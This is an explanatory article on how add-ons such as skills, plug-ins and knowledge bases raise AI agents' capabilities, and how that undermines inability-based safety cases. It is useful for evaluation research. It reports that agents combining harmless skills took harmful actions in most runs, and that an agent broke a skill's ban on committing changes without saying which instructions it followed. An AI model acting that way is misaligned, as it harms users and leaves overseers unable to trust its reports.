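# Skill files, plug-ins and knowledge bases as sources of capability in AI agents

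## What can be added to an agent, and what an inability argument says

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running a program, editing a file, searching the web or sending a message. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models. Many agents also accept material from people who had no part in building the model. A user can install a folder of instructions for filling in forms, connect the agent to a calendar, or give it a thousand pages of company manuals.

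An agent with skill files, plug-ins or knowledge bases loaded can complete tasks that the same model fails on its own, which is why people create them. This complicates safety testing, because developers have often defended releasing a model by citing tests it failed. It is still unclear whether a model's failure on its own shows any limit on what it can do with the right instructions loaded.

### The model and the software around it

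A language model consists of weights, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Whatever the model has retained from its training data is stored in these weights. The developer usually freezes them after training, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them.

The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including the user's request, the conversation so far and the contents of any files the agent has opened. A model with weights θ assigns a probability p(y | c; θ) to each possible continuation y of a context c. Retraining changes θ, while loading a document changes only c, but that can be enough to make an unlikely correct answer likely.

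The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. For example, when the model outputs a request to open a spreadsheet, the harness opens the file, adds the contents to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the task ends. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for the prompt and tool descriptions, while Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it as another word for the harness. Anthropic's engineers point out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

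Here, "the bare model" means the trained model with a plain prompt and no outside material loaded. "The system" means the model together with its harness, tools, permissions and everything loaded into it.

### Four kinds of add-on

An add-on is any externally written material that a user or operator loads into an agent. Most add-ons take one of four forms.

A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and optionally scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF files. Claude could already read PDFs well but had trouble manipulating them, for instance to fill in a form. The skill contains general instructions, a separate file about forms and a ready-made Python script that extracts every form field. The agent reads the instructions only when a task calls for them.

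A plug-in is an installable bundle that connects an agent to tools, services or code, and it may also contain skills. With a calendar plug-in, an agent can look up when two colleagues are free and send them a meeting invitation.

A knowledge base is a collection of documents. Software retrieves passages from it and places them in the model's context, a technique engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A shop might load its product manuals and returns policy so that its customer-service agent can answer from the relevant page.

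An instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads in every session of a project. In a software project, it might give the command for running the tests and the date format to use.

| Add-on | Facts | Procedures | Runnable code | Access to tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Yes | Yes | Yes, as bundled scripts | Only guidance on tools the agent already has |
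| Plug-in | Yes | Yes, through bundled skills | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge base | Yes | Yes, where the documents contain them | As text only | No |
| Instruction file | Yes, usually brief | Yes | As text only | No |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) would fill in the third row differently. In *SkillsBench*, a set of tests for measuring what skills contribute, they mark retrieval as offering no procedural guidance. That fits the common use of a knowledge base, which is looking up facts. But a collection of laboratory or repair manuals is full of procedures, and a search can return one as easily as a date. Skills and knowledge bases differ more in how the text is packaged than in what it can teach, so an evaluator who has tried one format has not accounted for the other.

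Text helps only if the model can follow it, whereas runnable code does part of the work itself. In the PDF example, the agent can run the extraction script without loading either the script or the PDF into its context. A model that could not have written the script can still use its output, and the system then succeeds at a step that the model never learned to do.

### From custom chatbots to a shared standard

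Early versions of these add-ons each worked in only one product. In November 2023 OpenAI let subscribers build custom versions of its chatbot ChatGPT, known as GPTs. The builder wrote standing instructions, uploaded files for the chatbot to consult and could connect it to outside services. A GPT thus combined an instruction file, a small knowledge base and something like a plug-in, but it ran only inside ChatGPT.

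A year later Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. The owner of a service writes one MCP server, and any compatible application can then use the service. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and other products had adopted it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. That month Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed the AGENTS.md format at the same time.

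MCP gave agents access to tools but did much less to supply the know-how for using them, and skills filled that gap. Anthropic published the skills format on October 16, 2025. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) says the company developed skills while working on Claude Code, its coding agent, which handled general knowledge work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. Jones writes in *Agent Skills* that an agent might know how to perform a task and still not know a team's process or what the team counts as a good result.

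The format spread quickly to other companies' agents. Within weeks, outside developers had written software to load skills into OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the code editor Cursor. In December 2025 VentureBeat reported that the developer Elias Judin had found skill folders inside ChatGPT and Codex with the same file names, metadata format and layout as Anthropic's. Anthropic released Agent Skills as an open standard on December 18, 2025.

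On October 22, 2026, Anthropic transferred the standard, including its name, logo, code repositories and website, to the Agentic AI Foundation. By then more than 70 agent platforms had integrated skills, and people had published about a million skills. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals. Security guidance for people who write and install skills was still an item on the proposed roadmap. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced the transfer along with three other new projects, including OpenSandbox, Alibaba's software for running agents' code in isolation.

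A skill written for one company's agent can work in a competitor's, and people keep writing skills long after a model is released. A developer who tests a model in spring therefore can't test it with a skill that somebody will publish in autumn.

### Safety cases and the tests behind them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a stated setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their example objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope lists the conditions under which the argument holds, including which later changes to the system require a new safety case.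 Add-ons are first a matter of scope, so a safety case has to cover them, exclude them or allow some margin for them.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help to cause serious harm. Evaluators usually start from a concrete threat and measure performance on proxy tasks that require the same abilities, rather than testing the harm itself. For cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve hidden text. In one of its threat models, a technical non-expert uses AI to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. A low score on the exercises is reassuring only to the extent that they are a good proxy for the real attack, under the conditions in which a real attacker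 would work.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. It matters because a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with its limits, such as a badly worded prompt, a missing tool or too few attempts. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) regard supervised fine-tuning, or further training on worked examples of the task, as the gold standard for elicitation. If the model still fails after that training, they count the failure as strong evidence of inability, at least for the strategies the examples cover. Loading a good skill is also a kind of elicitation, but it happens after release and may draw on expertise the evaluators never had.

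An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. Goemans and colleagues summarize the claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". Clymer and colleagues require it to hold "in any realistic setting". Agents now routinely use skills, so a realistic setting includes an agent with skills loaded. The claim therefore covers the whole system, even when the evidence comes from the bare model. Buhl and colleagues partly account for this gap by leaving a buffer for a year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding.

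In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on inability arguments, explicit or implicit. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to need other arguments as models grew stronger. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse capabilities, so developers probably already need other arguments in some fields. The inability argument remains more convincing for weaker models and for models from which a developer has tried to remove the dangerous knowledge. Outside documents could also make the most difference to these models.

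### A flood-risk task, with and without instructions

One task that Li and colleagues use is a harmless example of the problem. The agent receives streamflow records from the US Geological Survey (USGS) and has to identify the stations at risk of flooding, which requires estimating return periods. A flood with a return period of T years is one that the river has a 1/T probability of exceeding in any given year.

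Li and colleagues ran the task three times on each of 18 combinations of model and harness. Without a skill, the agents improvised, some applying a simple threshold and others fitting the wrong statistical distribution. They passed 1.9% of the time, or one run in 54.

The skill named the USGS's standard method, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and supplied the exact function calls and an explanation of the parameters. An analyst using this method takes the logarithm of each year's peak flow and computes the mean m, the standard deviation s and the skewness of the results. The flood with return period T then has a size Q given by log Q = m + K·s, where K depends on T and the skewness. With the skill available, the pass rate rose to 68.5% (37 of 54 runs). The weights, the data and the automatic pass/fail checks had not changed.

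An evaluator who had seen only the first set of runs would have concluded that these agents could hardly do the task. That would have been accurate for agents without instructions, but it would have badly underestimated what a user could get from them. The agents in the first set of runs already had a harness and tools, so they were better equipped than a bare model.

The example is extreme, with one of the ten largest gains in a set of 87 tasks. It also does not establish whether the skill taught the models anything new. The Log-Pearson method appears in hydrology textbooks and government guidance, so the models had very likely encountered it in training and failed to choose it. If so, stronger elicitation might have revealed the ability in advance. Evaluators would not have that chance with a procedure that appears nowhere in the training data.

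### Being able and being willing

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and willingness is whether it tries. The flood task tested only capability, since no model has a reason to refuse to analyse river data. Dangerous tasks involve both, and a test score may not separate them. A model that declines to write an attack program scores zero even if it could have written one.

In a safety case, refusals can't support an inability argument, which has to hold even with the safeguards removed. They belong in what Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, that the system could cause the harm but will reliably behave as intended. A control argument is that monitoring, restricted access or other safeguards would stop the system from causing harm.

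An add-on can affect a model's willingness as well as its capability. A standing instruction may change which requests the model accepts, and a dangerous job may look innocent once a skill has split it into routine steps. Behaviour does seem to depend on the set-up around a model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Yin and colleagues on 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. That result concerns architecture, though, so it is little help in estimating how far an installed skill would change what a model refuses.

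To measure how an add-on changes an agent's capability, an evaluator has to remove the effect of refusals. One way is to test a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse. Another is to compare scores with and without the add-on on harmless tasks that need similar skills.

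## How an agent finds, loads and runs added material

An add-on affects a task only if some of its text reaches the model's context or some of its code runs. The harness controls both and treats the four kinds of add-on differently, so an agent can have many add-ons installed while very little of their content reaches the model's context.

### The three stages of loading a skill

A complete skill can be very short. This one would help an agent write minutes for a residents' association:

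```
---
name: meeting-minutes
description: Turns rough notes into minutes for the residents' association. Use when the user asks for minutes or shares notes from a meeting.
---

# Meeting minutes

1. List who attended and who sent apologies.
2. Give each decision its own numbered line, with the vote count.
3. If the notes mention money, read references/budget-codes.md
   and add the right code.
4. Run scripts/action_table.py on the draft to build the table of actions.
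```

The lines between the dashes are the skill's metadata. The Agent Skills *Specification* allows up to 64 characters for the name and 1,024 for the description, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it.

The Agent Skills website calls the three loading stages discovery, activation and execution. At startup the harness puts the name and description of each installed skill into the context, so the model has the minutes skill's description but not its four steps. When a user pastes in some notes and asks for minutes, the model can match the request to the description and have the harness open SKILL.md, which adds the full instructions to the context. The agent then carries them out, opening the budget codes only if the notes mention money and running the script at step 4.

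Anthropic's Claude Platform documentation illustrates the same process with a PDF skill. When asked to extract and summarize a document's text, Claude reads the skill's main instructions but does not open the separate guide to filling in forms.

### The cost in context

Models process text in tokens, which in English average about three-quarters of a word. The specification estimates 100 tokens of metadata per skill and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the body. Suppose a user installs N skills with d tokens of description and b tokens of body each, and a task calls for k of them. For 100 skills, one of which the agent uses, the totals are:

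- everything loaded at once: N(d + b) = 100 × 5,100 = 510,000 tokens
- loaded on demand: Nd + kb = 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 tokens

The first figure is more than twice a 200,000-token context window. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) gives smaller figures, about 50 tokens of metadata and 500 of instructions, but loading only the metadata still takes about a tenth as many tokens as loading the instructions. Bundled files take up no context until the agent opens them.

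Claude Code limits the list of skills to 1% of the context window. If the list is too long, according to Anthropic's documentation, the harness keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the limit at 8,000 characters for two Claude models, enough for only about 20 descriptions of 100 tokens, and raised it for their own experiments. A newly installed skill has no record of use, so its description is probably among the first dropped. An evaluator who installs a skill among many others should check that the model received its description.

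Once the agent opens a skill, its instructions stay in the context for the rest of the session. But when a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary and reattaches the most recently used skills, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total. Skills used earlier can drop out.

### Knowledge bases, instruction files and plug-ins

With a knowledge base, search software selects the text. It first splits the documents into passages of perhaps 500 tokens. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. These vectors form the index. When a question arrives, the software converts it into a vector q and ranks the passages by the cosine similarity between q and each passage vector p, q·p / (|q||p|). It inserts the top few passages into the model's context, and the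 model answers from that context.

Similar wording is an imperfect guide to usefulness. When Yan and colleagues scored the similarity of skill descriptions from different projects, at most 37% of pairs scoring below 0.9 did the same job. Splitting documents into pieces also causes trouble, because a search may return step 6 of a repair procedure without the warning attached to step 2.

The harness always loads an instruction file, so the model can't overlook it in a search or a list, but the file takes up space in the context window even when it is irrelevant to the task. Anthropic recommends turning a section of CLAUDE.md into a skill once it has grown from a fact into a procedure.

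A plug-in adds descriptions of its tools to the context, including what each tool does and what inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as a calendar query with two names and a date. The harness passes the request to the connected service, which does the work on its own computers and returns the result as text. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists this outside execution as a feature of both tools and skills that system prompts and retrieved memories lack.

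| Example | In the context from the start | Added during the task | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 skills, one used | Names and descriptions | One SKILL.md | 10,000 + 5,000 |
| Knowledge base of 1,000 passages | Little or nothing | Five passages per search | 2,500 per search |
| Instruction file | The whole file | Nothing | 2,000 in every session |
| Plug-in with 20 tools | Tool descriptions, 200 tokens each | Results of calls | 4,000 + results |

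The sizes of the last three are only illustrative.

### Capability the model only has to call

Any bundled script runs outside the context, like the PDF script described earlier. The Claude Platform documentation gives the example of a form checker that returns "Validation passed" or an error message. To use it, the model needs information about when to run the checker, which file to give it and what the result means, but not about how to check a form. In a longer example from Anthropic's documentation, a Python script scans a software project, adds up file sizes and writes an interactive web page, and the model's main job is to start the script.

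Some scripts add no new capability. Anthropic staff noticed that Claude kept writing the same program to apply the company's styling to slides, so they asked it to save a copy as a tool. This mainly avoided repeated work. A specialist's program that Claude could not write would have loaded the same way but given the system a new ability.

Evaluators can't find an ability that comes from an external program by testing the model without it, however thorough the tests. Better prompts or further training may bring out knowledge already in the model's weights, but they don't show what a program on another computer would add. If a working tool for a dangerous task exists or might soon exist, anyone arguing that the model can't do the task has to show that it couldn't operate the tool. This is hard to show for a model trained to use tools.

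The harness still limits what a skill can do. According to the Claude Platform documentation, skills on Anthropic's API have no network access and cannot install packages. In Claude Code they have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer, so a skill that downloads data would work only there. A skill in Claude Code can also pre-approve tools, so the agent uses them without asking the user, and it can contain commands the harness runs before the model receives the instructions. An evaluation therefore needs to state the permissions it used as well as the skills.

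### Finding the right skill

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill as "not self-executing". The agent has to decide whether the skill applies, which parts to follow and when to give up on it, and it can get any of these decisions wrong.

The agent has to decide whether the skill applies, which parts to follow and when to give up on it, and it can get any of these decisions wrong.

Sometimes the agent never opens the skill it needs. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each matched to one of 79 real skills. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 32%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose to 65% in OpenAI's Codex, so the harness accounted for much of the difference. Putting the full skill into the initial instructions helped most with the models that were worst at selecting the right skill. It did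 little for models that had already found the skill, because they followed it about equally well either way.

Agents select skills less reliably from larger collections, though the pattern varies. Han and colleagues found that most of the decline came between one installed skill and ten, with little change up to 30. When agents failed to open the right skill, they usually opened none rather than a wrong one. *SkillCoach* (2026), which tested larger collections, found that selection began to degrade at 26 or 27 irrelevant skills for DeepSeek V4 Flash and at about 194 for another model.

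An agent's poor selection of skills offers little protection against deliberate misuse. In Claude Code, a user can load a skill directly by typing its name, and can load up to six in one message. A test in which the agent has to find the skill itself measures ordinary use and may understate what a determined user could achieve.

Agents can also pick the wrong skill when two do the same job. Yan and colleagues tested 312 such pairs on three Claude models. Installing the second skill reduced use of the first by 19.9 percentage points, while installing an unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9 points. The agents completed just as many tasks with the second skill installed. In one run, the original skill prohibited committing changes to the project's version history, but the agent used the other skill, committed the changes and completed the task. When agents switched skills, their final replies named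 the skill they had used in only 0.9% of runs, so an evaluator has to read the log of an agent's actions to learn which instructions it followed.

### How much of a skill the agent acts on

Opening the right skill doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow all of it. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) studied this using the SkillsBench tasks, which include the flood-risk example. They converted the 202 skills attached to the tasks into 4,283 rules that an observer could check. One rule requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. A run covers this rule if the agent adds such values. The agent passes if it uses formulas and fails if it calculates the numbers elsewhere and pastes them in. If it adds no calculated values, the rule counts as uncovered rather than violated.

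Across five combinations of model and harness, the runs covered on average only 38.66% to 45.51% of the rules. Agents followed 73.3% of the covered rules in successful runs and 69.5% in failed ones. That gap is too small to explain much, especially because the language model that judged the runs agreed with human labels only 82% of the time.

Tan and colleagues then rewrote the skills for failed tasks to emphasize instructions that the agents had ignored, without adding new information. On average, 16.0% of the reruns succeeded, from 7.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 30.7% for GPT-5.5. Agents therefore seem to fail some tasks because they neglect useful instructions they already have. But the researchers did not rerun the tasks with the original wording for comparison, so some of the reruns may have succeeded by luck.

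Low coverage is often harmless, since an agent asked to extract text has no reason to fill in forms. But it limits what a test can show about an add-on. If a skill contains ten procedures and the test tasks call for one, the results provide almost no evidence about the other nine.

### When two skills conflict

An agent may act on only one skill even when two are fully loaded. For *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) wrote 16 pairs of skills for tasks such as writing commit messages and bug reports. Each skill had six rules and a worked example. One rule in each skill contradicted a rule in the other, so an agent with both loaded could follow at most 11 of the 12 rules, or about 92%.

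Seven models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was loaded alone, but only 61% to 62% when a competing skill was loaded too. Adding an unrelated skill instead made no difference, so the extra length was not the cause. In 45% to 78% of outputs, the model followed every rule unique to one skill and dropped every rule unique to the other, even though those rules were compatible.

The worked examples caused most of this, because each showed an output that followed only one skill. When both files ended with an example that followed both skills, complete takeovers fell to between 1% and 15% of outputs on the six models tested. With a single merged file written by Claude Opus 5.5, all seven models followed 96% to 99% of the achievable rules. *SkillFusion* (2026) automates a similar process, using a language model to find contradictory instructions and rewrite them to state when each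 applies. A poor result from two skills loaded side by side may therefore be due more to how the skills were combined than to the system's limits.

### What skills can do together

A skill can also call other skills. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition for using it, π the policy that chooses each step, T the condition for stopping and R the interface through which an agent or another skill can call it. The policy can choose either a basic action or another skill, so one skill can coordinate several others. Anthropic describes a skill for analysing competitors that draws on web search, internal databases, Slack messages and Notion pages, none of which could supply the finished report alone.

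The same mechanism can combine ordinary skills in a harmful way. Suppose one skill lists files that nobody has opened for a year, and another deletes whatever files it receives. Each is useful on its own, but an agent that passes the first skill's list straight to the second could erase an archive.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested similar combinations, in which one skill finds specific targets and another acts on them. The first skill alone led to harmful actions in 0% of runs on every model, and the second alone in an average of 1.4%. With both available, the rate exceeded 90% for DeepSeek-V4 but was lower for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A reviewer who scanned each skill separately before installation could easily have approved both.

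Testing every combination of skills is impractical. A collection of 100 skills contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and the roughly one million published skills form about 500 billion. The skills in most pairs are unrelated, so evaluators could focus on pairs in which one skill produces something the other can use.

A chain also depends on the agent selecting each skill in it. If the agent selects each of three skills independently with probability p, it selects all three with probability p³. At the selection rates that Han and colleagues measured in Claude Code, the probability of selecting all three is about 92% for GPT-5.5 and 3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same chain could therefore be dependable with one model even if it almost never works with another.

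## What a model can learn from text it is given

Once a skill or a retrieved passage is in the context, the model still has to be able to use it. In the flood-risk task, the instructions may only have pointed the agents to a statistical method they had already learned in training. To test whether a model can learn something new from text, researchers need material that cannot have been in its training data. They have used a grammar of a little-known language, the laws of invented countries and made-up programming languages.

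### How text changes the computation

In-context learning means performing a new task using text in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The term first referred to learning a task from a few worked examples, but many researchers now also use it for learning from manuals, rulebooks and data.

Training fixes the weights, but a model also computes a great many numbers afresh for every text. Nearly all language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and update that vector layer by layer. In simplified form, one layer changes the vector zᵢ of token i to

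zᵢ + f(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ)

The sum runs over token i and all the tokens before it. vⱼ is a vector computed from token j, and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. Training determines f and the rules for computing aᵢⱼ and vⱼ, but the values of aᵢⱼ and vⱼ depend on the text.

Suppose a user defines a "florp" as a boat with two masts and later in the same prompt asks how many masts a florp has. As the model processes the question, it can give most of its attention to the definition, so the word "two" shapes the answer. Without the definition, a model with the same weights could only guess. The model retains nothing afterwards, so it can't answer the question in a new session unless someone supplies the definition again.

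### What a prompt could do in principle

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. A computable function is one that some computer program could work out, given unlimited time and memory. They constructed a transformer Γ such that every computable function φ has a prompt π_φ for which, whatever the input x,

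readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

The dot joins the prompt to the encoded input, and "readout" extracts the answer from the transformer's output. Γ is the same for every function, and each function uses a single prompt for inputs of any length.

The proof turns the transformer into an interpreter for programs. Qiu and colleagues write φ as a program for an imaginary computer with two tapes of 0s and 1s. The computer can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. The prompt is this program, written in an alphabet of 23 tokens, and it supplies everything specific to the task. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time, records each step in its output, and uses this record to determine what the tapes contain.

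The theorem depends on conditions that no commercial model meets. Qiu and colleagues designed the weights by hand instead of training them. Their transformer divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest, whereas real models spread attention over all tokens. Their transformer also does exact arithmetic and can write as many steps as the computation needs. A real model has a limited context window and makes mistakes. If it had an independent 99.9% chance of getting each step right, it would complete 1,000 steps without error 37% of the time and 10,000 steps less than 0.01% of the time.

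The proof is therefore little help in predicting which prompts will work on a model such as GPT-5.1, whose weights come from training on text. It doesn't supply missing expertise either, since anyone writing π_φ first needs a program for φ. But it does mean that a developer can't argue for safety by saying that a transformer's fixed, finite weights prevent any text from making it perform a task, and needs evidence from tests of the trained model instead.

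### Facts, procedures and new skills

A boiler manual might state the correct water pressure, list seven steps for restarting the boiler, and describe how the water circuit works. A model can answer a question about the pressure by finding one sentence. To follow the restart procedure, it has to be able to perform every step in the right order. Diagnosing a fault that the manual never mentions is harder, because the model has to work out its own steps from the description, which is the closest of the three to acquiring a new skill.

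*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for documents that contain images. At the first level, the model has to find and combine evidence. At the second, it has to apply a familiar method to new information. In one such task, the model calculates a company's return on equity by multiplying its profit margin, asset turnover and equity multiplier. The formula is standard, but the model has to find the numbers in a long financial report. At the third level, it has to learn new rules or draw new conclusions from the context.

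The best of six models scored only 0.28 out of 1 overall. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B led on the first and third levels, and Qwen3.5-Plus led on the second. A model's success at finding facts in a document therefore does not reliably predict how well it will use them.

### Translating from one grammar book

In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, which tests whether a model can translate Kalamang using only reference material in its context. Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) reports that the material includes a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences. Tanzer and colleagues also prepared extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens from the book.

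Longer context windows soon made it possible to load the whole book. In early 2024 Google reported nearly human-level results for Gemini 1.5, according to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*. The comparison was weaker than it sounds because the person who provided the human translations was not fluent in Kalamang and also rated both them and the model's. The original test sets also had just 50 short, easy sentences each.

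The book contains explanations of the grammar and more than 1,000 translated example sentences, and either could have produced the result. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts of the book and having it translate 100 sentences. They scored the translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many words and short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation.

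| Text supplied | Length in tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The model translated into English as well with the book's examples alone as with the whole book, though the examples made up less than a fifth of the text. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples neatly with word-by-word analyses.

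The explanations alone still doubled the score. Aycock and colleagues attribute this improvement to vocabulary rather than to the model learning grammar. Across their tests, scores rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, and even explanations of grammar contain some of the language's words. The correlation doesn't rule out that the grammar also helped. In a separate test, adding a long, standardized description of the language's grammatical features to the examples made Gemini up to 3 percentage points better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

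Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini on the example sentences, and it scored 6 to 12 points lower than when it had the same sentences in its context. They suspect this was because Gemini had already been trained extensively to follow instructions. At least in this case, an evaluator who relied on fine-tuning would have underestimated what the model could do with text in its context. This complicates the view of Clymer and colleagues that fine-tuning is the gold standard for elicitation.

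The tests used models from 2024. Later models that reason at length before answering may benefit more from explanations. Still, an evaluator choosing reference material for a test should include worked examples where they exist.

### Learning from unfamiliar material

CL-bench covers a much wider range of tasks than translation. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, released it in February with 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubrics, which are yes-or-no checks on an answer. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks, inventing material, altering real documents or choosing niche and very recent sources. When Dou and colleagues withheld the contexts, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks.

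A task counts as solved only if the answer passes every rubric, and tasks have an average of 16.6 rubrics. The ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These scores are low, but a model without the contexts would have solved almost none of the tasks. The text therefore let the models do hundreds of tasks that they could not have done from memory.

Models did better when the context stated the rules. On questions about applying legal and regulatory provisions, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Giving legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and judging a situation, was harder, and Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points lower on it. The average fell to 11.8% on tasks that involved finding patterns in data or reasoning inside a simulated environment.

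One task gave the model the documentation for a drone delivery system. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected the function and offered an alternative. But it left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or destination, so it passed two of the four rubrics and failed the task.

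Near misses of this kind are common. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 passed 76% of the rubrics but only 22.6% of the tasks, since passing a task required passing all its rubrics. It missed exactly one rubric in 281 tasks, and counting those as solved would raise its score to about 37%. Its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. With an average of 16.6 rubrics per task, it would have solved only about 1% of the tasks (0.76^16.6) if it had failed rubrics independently.

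In three-quarters of those 281 tasks, the missed rubric concerned a local rule, such as a required label or the order of items, rather than a fact. A missing label might not matter to someone using the answer, but a skipped safety check could ruin the whole procedure. The pass rate counts both as failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often an answer would be useful.

Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the context's requirements before answering, check its draft against the list and repair any violations. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. The lists covered 94.4% of the local rules in the rubrics, so the model could find the rules when asked. Of twelve other methods, several based on better retrieval, ten scored below the plain prompt and two beat it by less than a point. The model saw sample requirements from other tasks before writing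 its lists, so part of the gain may come from learning what the benchmark's graders look for.

### Turning a context into a skill

Ctx2Skill automatically writes a skill from a long document. *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a loop in which one copy of a model invents five tasks from the document, another tries to solve them, and a judge marks the answers. Further copies diagnose the failures and revise a short Markdown file of rules and procedures. Tasks that proved easy lead to harder ones in the next round. After five rounds, the software tests each version of the file on a mix of hard and easy tasks and keeps the best. That file then goes into the system prompt whenever the model works with the document.

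On CL-bench, the skill files added 5.4 percentage points to GPT-4.1's score of 11.1%, 4.7 points to GPT-5.1's 21.1% and 3.2 points to GPT-5.2's 18.2%. Skill files that the model wrote in a single pass added only about one point. In every condition the model also had the full document, so the files gave it no new information. The gains came from picking out the important rules and restating them clearly.

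Further rounds of revision tended to make the files worse. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of the tasks with the first-round files and 14.7% with the fifth-round ones, apparently because later versions filled up with fixes for unusual cases. Results also depended on which model wrote the files. Files written by GPT-5.1 raised GPT-4.1's score to 16.1%, close to the 16.5% it reached with its own. GPT-4.1's files raised GPT-5.1's score to only 23.1%, compared with 25.8% with its own. A weaker model can thus benefit from a skill written by a stronger model, including a model released after the weaker one's safety tests.

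In October 2026, Qi, Hu and colleagues (*Ask Before You Answer*, 2026) tried Ctx2Skill on newer models using CL-bench Life, a companion test of 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats and fitness logs. They also tested their own method, QERA, which, before answering, lists what the user wants and what to look up, then checks the result.

| Model | Tasks solved directly | With Ctx2Skill | With QERA |
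|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 19.0% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.5% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| GLM-5 | 9.9% | 11.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.1% | 13.1% | 16.5% |

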